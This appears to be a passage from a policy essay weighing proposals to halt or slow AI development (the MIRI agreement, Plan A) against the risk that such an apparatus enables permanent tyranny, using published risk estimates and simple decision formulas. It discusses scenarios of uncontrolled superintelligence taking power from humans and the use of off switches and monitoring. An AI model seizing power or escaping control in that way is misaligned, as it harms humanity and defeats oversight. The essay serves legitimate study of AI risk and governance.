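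Both plans deny that there is a trade-off, because they expect q₁ to be lower than q₀. Scher and colleagues concede that people could misuse their agreement's tracking of chips and researchers, but claim that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". On that course, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. The introduction to AI 2040's *Plan A* goes further, recalling the group's earlier prediction that the race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Taken literally, that means p₀ and q₀ add up to 100 per cent, so the race has no chance of ending well.

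Barnett and Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, had been less confident six months earlier. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compared four paths for AI and rated the dangers of each, including "bad lock-in", which covers outcomes such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
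| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, lock-in is no less likely under a halt than under light regulation, so q₁ and q₀ are about equal. The two positions are compatible because Barnett and Scher do not expect light regulation to last and think it could turn into a national project, which they rate as more dangerous. But the ratings are their own judgements. Their "low" rating for the risk of war under a halt is also debatable, because the later draft treaty allows members to bomb data centres.

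The argument that q₀ is high is also limited because a company can become a dictator through superintelligence only if the superintelligence obeys it. Scher and colleagues make their argument conditional on somebody achieving this. Someone who thinks a superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone must think a human dictator in charge of one is very unlikely, because p₀ and q₀ can't add up to more than 100 per cent. The argument about company dictators therefore matters mainly to people who expect AI to be controllable. Anyone without that expectation already has a strong reason to support the agreement, as long as they think it would hold.

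### Published estimates

Many estimates of AI risk are around 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues describe a 10 per cent chance of extinction as a common view among experts. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Some of these estimates include disasters from which civilisation could recover.

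The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates a 1 in 10 chance that AI out of human control causes an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord started from an expert view that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost everything within that century, so his figure implies a risk of about 1 in 5 if it does. Because his estimate already allows for the possibility that humanity comes to take the danger seriously and responds, his p₀, the risk in a world without the apparatus, would presumably be higher.

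People with a good record in forecasting have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions about nearer events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups argued for months but barely changed their estimates. Neither group predicted short-term AI progress especially well. Both thought it unlikely that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but two companies' systems did so in July that year.

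Estimates of the risk of tyranny are fewer and cruder than those of AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* multiplies three guesses about the next century: a 25 per cent chance that technology allows a regime to entrench itself indefinitely, a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. Doubling all three guesses would multiply the result by eight, to 2.5 per cent. The article says its numbers could be far off in either direction.

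Althaus, who has studied the risks from malevolent leaders, cites the same article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, about ninety times lower than its current figure. His own estimate of the chance that a totalitarian regime will control a substantial part of humanity's future is considerably higher, though he says he hasn't thought about it much. He also doubts the article's assumption that other countries would have strong incentives to resist such a regime. 80,000 Hours gives this expected resistance as one reason for its low final guess.

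Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, which is about half a per cent per century if the risk is spread evenly. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one remains. This 250-fold difference is the closest thing in print to an estimate of q₁ against q₀ for a world government. It does not apply to the MIRI agreement or Plan A, which both keep separate states, but it suggests he would be most alarmed by changes to such an agreement that reduced the number of independent countries.

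Caplan describes his number as a guess. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that anyone his chapter frightened was taking him too seriously.

None of these numbers comes from a record of similar events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can predict car crashes because they have seen millions of them, and astronomers can estimate asteroid strikes from physics, but nobody has comparable data or theory for superintelligence. And nobody can test a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that has never happened. The same criticism applies to estimates of permanent tyranny, although sceptics of AI risk raise it less often in that case.

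Even weak estimates can show how much each disagreement matters. Suppose the AI risk is 10 per cent, as Ord estimates, the risk of permanent tyranny is 0.3 per cent, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and the apparatus halves the AI risk. If permanent tyranny is as far below extinction as a good future is above it (v = −1), the apparatus could raise the risk of tyranny by 2.5 percentage points, about eight times the starting risk, and still break even. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent replaces Ord's figure, the apparatus does more harm than good once it raises the risk of tyranny by more than about 0.1 points, a third of the starting risk.

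### Whether people could recover from tyranny

Extinction is permanent, but every totalitarian regime that has fallen has left survivors. Some of these regimes were brief, such as the Khmer Rouge, which ruled Cambodia for four years but killed about a quarter of the population. Someone who expects any tyranny to end within a few generations should therefore accept a considerable risk of it to avoid extinction.

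History only partly supports this. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, so a regime can last a very long time even with today's technology. In a 2005 note for Econlib, Caplan wrote that the deep question is whether past regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Past cases can't show whether a regime with advanced AI would last longer, because no past regime had it.

The formula can allow for recovery. Suppose q covers every global tyranny, whether or not it ends, and r is the share that become permanent. If a permanent tyranny scores −1 and a temporary one 0.9, because a long good future follows it, the average score is

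v = −r + 0.9(1 − r)

In the example at the start of this section, the apparatus failed if v was below −0.5. Here it fails only if r is above about 0.74. Somebody who thinks permanent tyranny is far worse than extinction could therefore still accept the apparatus if at least about a quarter of the tyrannies would end. However, the 0.9 is generous, because it depends on counting the victims of a temporary tyranny as a small loss compared with the people who would live afterwards. Many would reject that way of counting.

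Tyranny might also cover only part of the world. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime that entrenches itself in one powerful country. If the regime ruled a fifth of humanity, with a v of −1 for its subjects, and everyone else lived well, the average v for the world would be 0.6. This is also the outcome that Plan A and the MIRI agreement seem most likely to make worse, since their inspectors would check how a government uses its chips, not how it treats its citizens.

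People disagree about v even for a tyranny that is worldwide and permanent. One argument for a high value is that rulers with superintelligence would be so rich that, even if only a few of them wanted to, they could keep everyone in comfort for a tiny fraction of their wealth. But their subjects would have no remedy if the rulers changed their minds. On the other side, 80,000 Hours says permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and adds that an oppressive state could also mistreat AI systems, if they deserve moral consideration. That would allow suffering on a scale with no human precedent.

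AI disasters also differ in how permanent they are. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes people might cause by using AI as a tool, such as engineered diseases and wars. They reserve the word "irreversible" for AI systems that take power from humans. If the apparatus mainly prevented survivable disasters, accepting any risk of permanent tyranny would be much harder to justify.

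### Whether to act before the danger is clear

A government that waits for clearer evidence avoids building the apparatus if the danger turns out not to be real, but it may act too late if it is. Let d be the chance that the danger is real, and h the chance that, if it is, convincing evidence arrives too late. Let G be the net benefit of an apparatus that is needed and in time, and L the net cost of one that was never needed. Acting now is better than waiting if

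d × h × G > (1 − d) × L

With invented values of 30 per cent for d, 0.18 for G and 0.02 for L on the scale used above, acting now is better if h is above about 26 per cent. Someone fairly doubtful about the danger could favour early action because they expect little warning, while someone more worried could favour waiting because they expect plenty.

Scher and colleagues think there might be very little warning, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They also argue that accepting even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is inconsistent with how society treats other dangers. Nuclear regulators, for example, demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But nuclear engineers can test the pumps and valves behind their estimates, so those risks are much better established.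 Safety rules for a power station also don't create a risk of tyranny that has to be weighed against their benefits.

Caplan draws the opposite lesson from history. He argues that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems were as intolerable as people thought at the time. Many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century became rich through gradual growth, while many that waged "total war" on it had famines. He is particularly frightened that exaggerated fears of doomsday might be used to justify a world government.

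His examples are good evidence that drastic programmes can do more harm than the problems they target. They are weaker evidence for waiting, because poor countries could watch what happened to others and change course. If an uncontrolled superintelligence destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to learn from that first failure. But anyone who predicts the end of the world can make this argument, so it can't replace evidence that the danger is real.

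An apparatus may also be hard to shut down. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, including years of success in solving AI control problems, agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence, and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders might add others, such as progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition is sensible, but a government that liked its new powers could always say that one of them had not yet been met.

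Some proposals would prepare governments to halt AI development without committing them to do it. Barnett and Scher, for example, want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed for a halt. They think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop. Preparation would reduce h, because governments could act faster once evidence arrived. It would also raise the risk of tyranny somewhat before it removed any risk from AI, which is Bostrom's worry about "turnkey totalitarianism".

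Fist and colleagues propose more cautious preparations. Their 23 measures are meant to have little downside, or to bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. They include giving the public more information about such research and improving governments' ability to respond to it. In the formula, this keeps L close to zero, so acting early makes sense even for people who think d is small. It probably also keeps G small, since such modest measures are unlikely to stop a determined race by themselves.

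### The alternatives

So far p₀ and q₀ have stood for the risks in a world with no apparatus. They can also stand for the risks under another policy, and the apparatus is worth building only if it beats the best alternative policy. Some of the alternatives could operate alongside it.

**Defence-first technology.** Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism" in a 2023 essay. He wants developers to favour technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters against disease, secure software and tools for checking information. In terms of the formula, this could lower p without raising q, and any policy that does so passes whatever the value of v, provided it costs little.

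Building defences might fail mainly because attack may stay cheaper than defence. Releasing two diseases at once would cost far less than preparing every country for both. Scher and colleagues add that superintelligence might bring new kinds of technology, such as methods of psychological manipulation, that nobody would have prepared for. It is also hard to be sure that a tool will mainly help defenders. 80,000 Hours points out that a totalitarian state could use better cybersecurity to protect a dangerous AI project from disruption by other countries.

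In a January 2025 sequel, Buterin himself considered, as a fallback, hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so nobody could use the system to switch off a single opponent, though its operators could still threaten everyone at once.

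Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks. This would be useful even if they are wrong that AI is a normal technology, and it would give no government new control over research. But resilience depends on people learning what to repair from repeated failures. It would fail if AI advanced too fast for people to learn and make repairs, or if a single failure were irreversible.

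**Competing institutions.** Krier suggests that many competing or overlapping institutions could reduce the need for one globally coordinated regime. Different institutions could try different rules, and none could impose its mistakes on everyone. He finds it unimaginative to picture superintelligence curing cancer while people still rely on top-down control to govern it. He also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be a single entity with its own drives, so he sees less need for a single response.

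Plan A replies that it is the competitive version of AI governance, because many companies and countries would share the frontier and have ten years to experiment instead of a few months. That answers the charge that the plan calls for a central planner, but the companies would still compete under limits that two governments enforce. Without such limits, Krier's approach might fail. Competition corrects errors best when the people who make them suffer the consequences, but the institution with the loosest rules could attract the most reckless developer, whose mistake would harm people everywhere.

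The United States could race ahead, slow its rivals down and use its lead to make superintelligence safe. Barnett and Scher base their version of this strategy on essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Amodei. The government would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, control its AI and turn its advantage into lasting dominance, all without a power grab at home. If each of these four steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four would succeed would be about 41 per cent.

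Rivals are the most obvious obstacle, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any aggressive attempt at dominance before it succeeds. The lead might also be too short to be useful, and AI 2040 doesn't expect the winner of a race to slow down voluntarily for safety. Success would be dangerous too, because one government would control the most powerful technology in the world and no other country could check it. Critics of the apparatus who prefer this strategy on grounds of liberty therefore trust that government more than they would trust two rivals.

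**A complete halt.** The MIRI agreement is the most detailed proposal for stopping progress towards superintelligence altogether. The AI Futures Project calls this option Plan S, for "shut it all down". A halt needs much of the same apparatus as a slowdown, but governments would have no superintelligence to monopolise. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, prefers a halt to Plan A because he thinks people working on AI safety with the help of AI would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He hopes trying Plan A might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt.

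The AI Futures Project expects that a halt would most likely fail by ending too soon, and thinks it would be hard to win support for one. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for decades. Over decades, the lost benefits, c in the formula, would also grow, because some patients would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.
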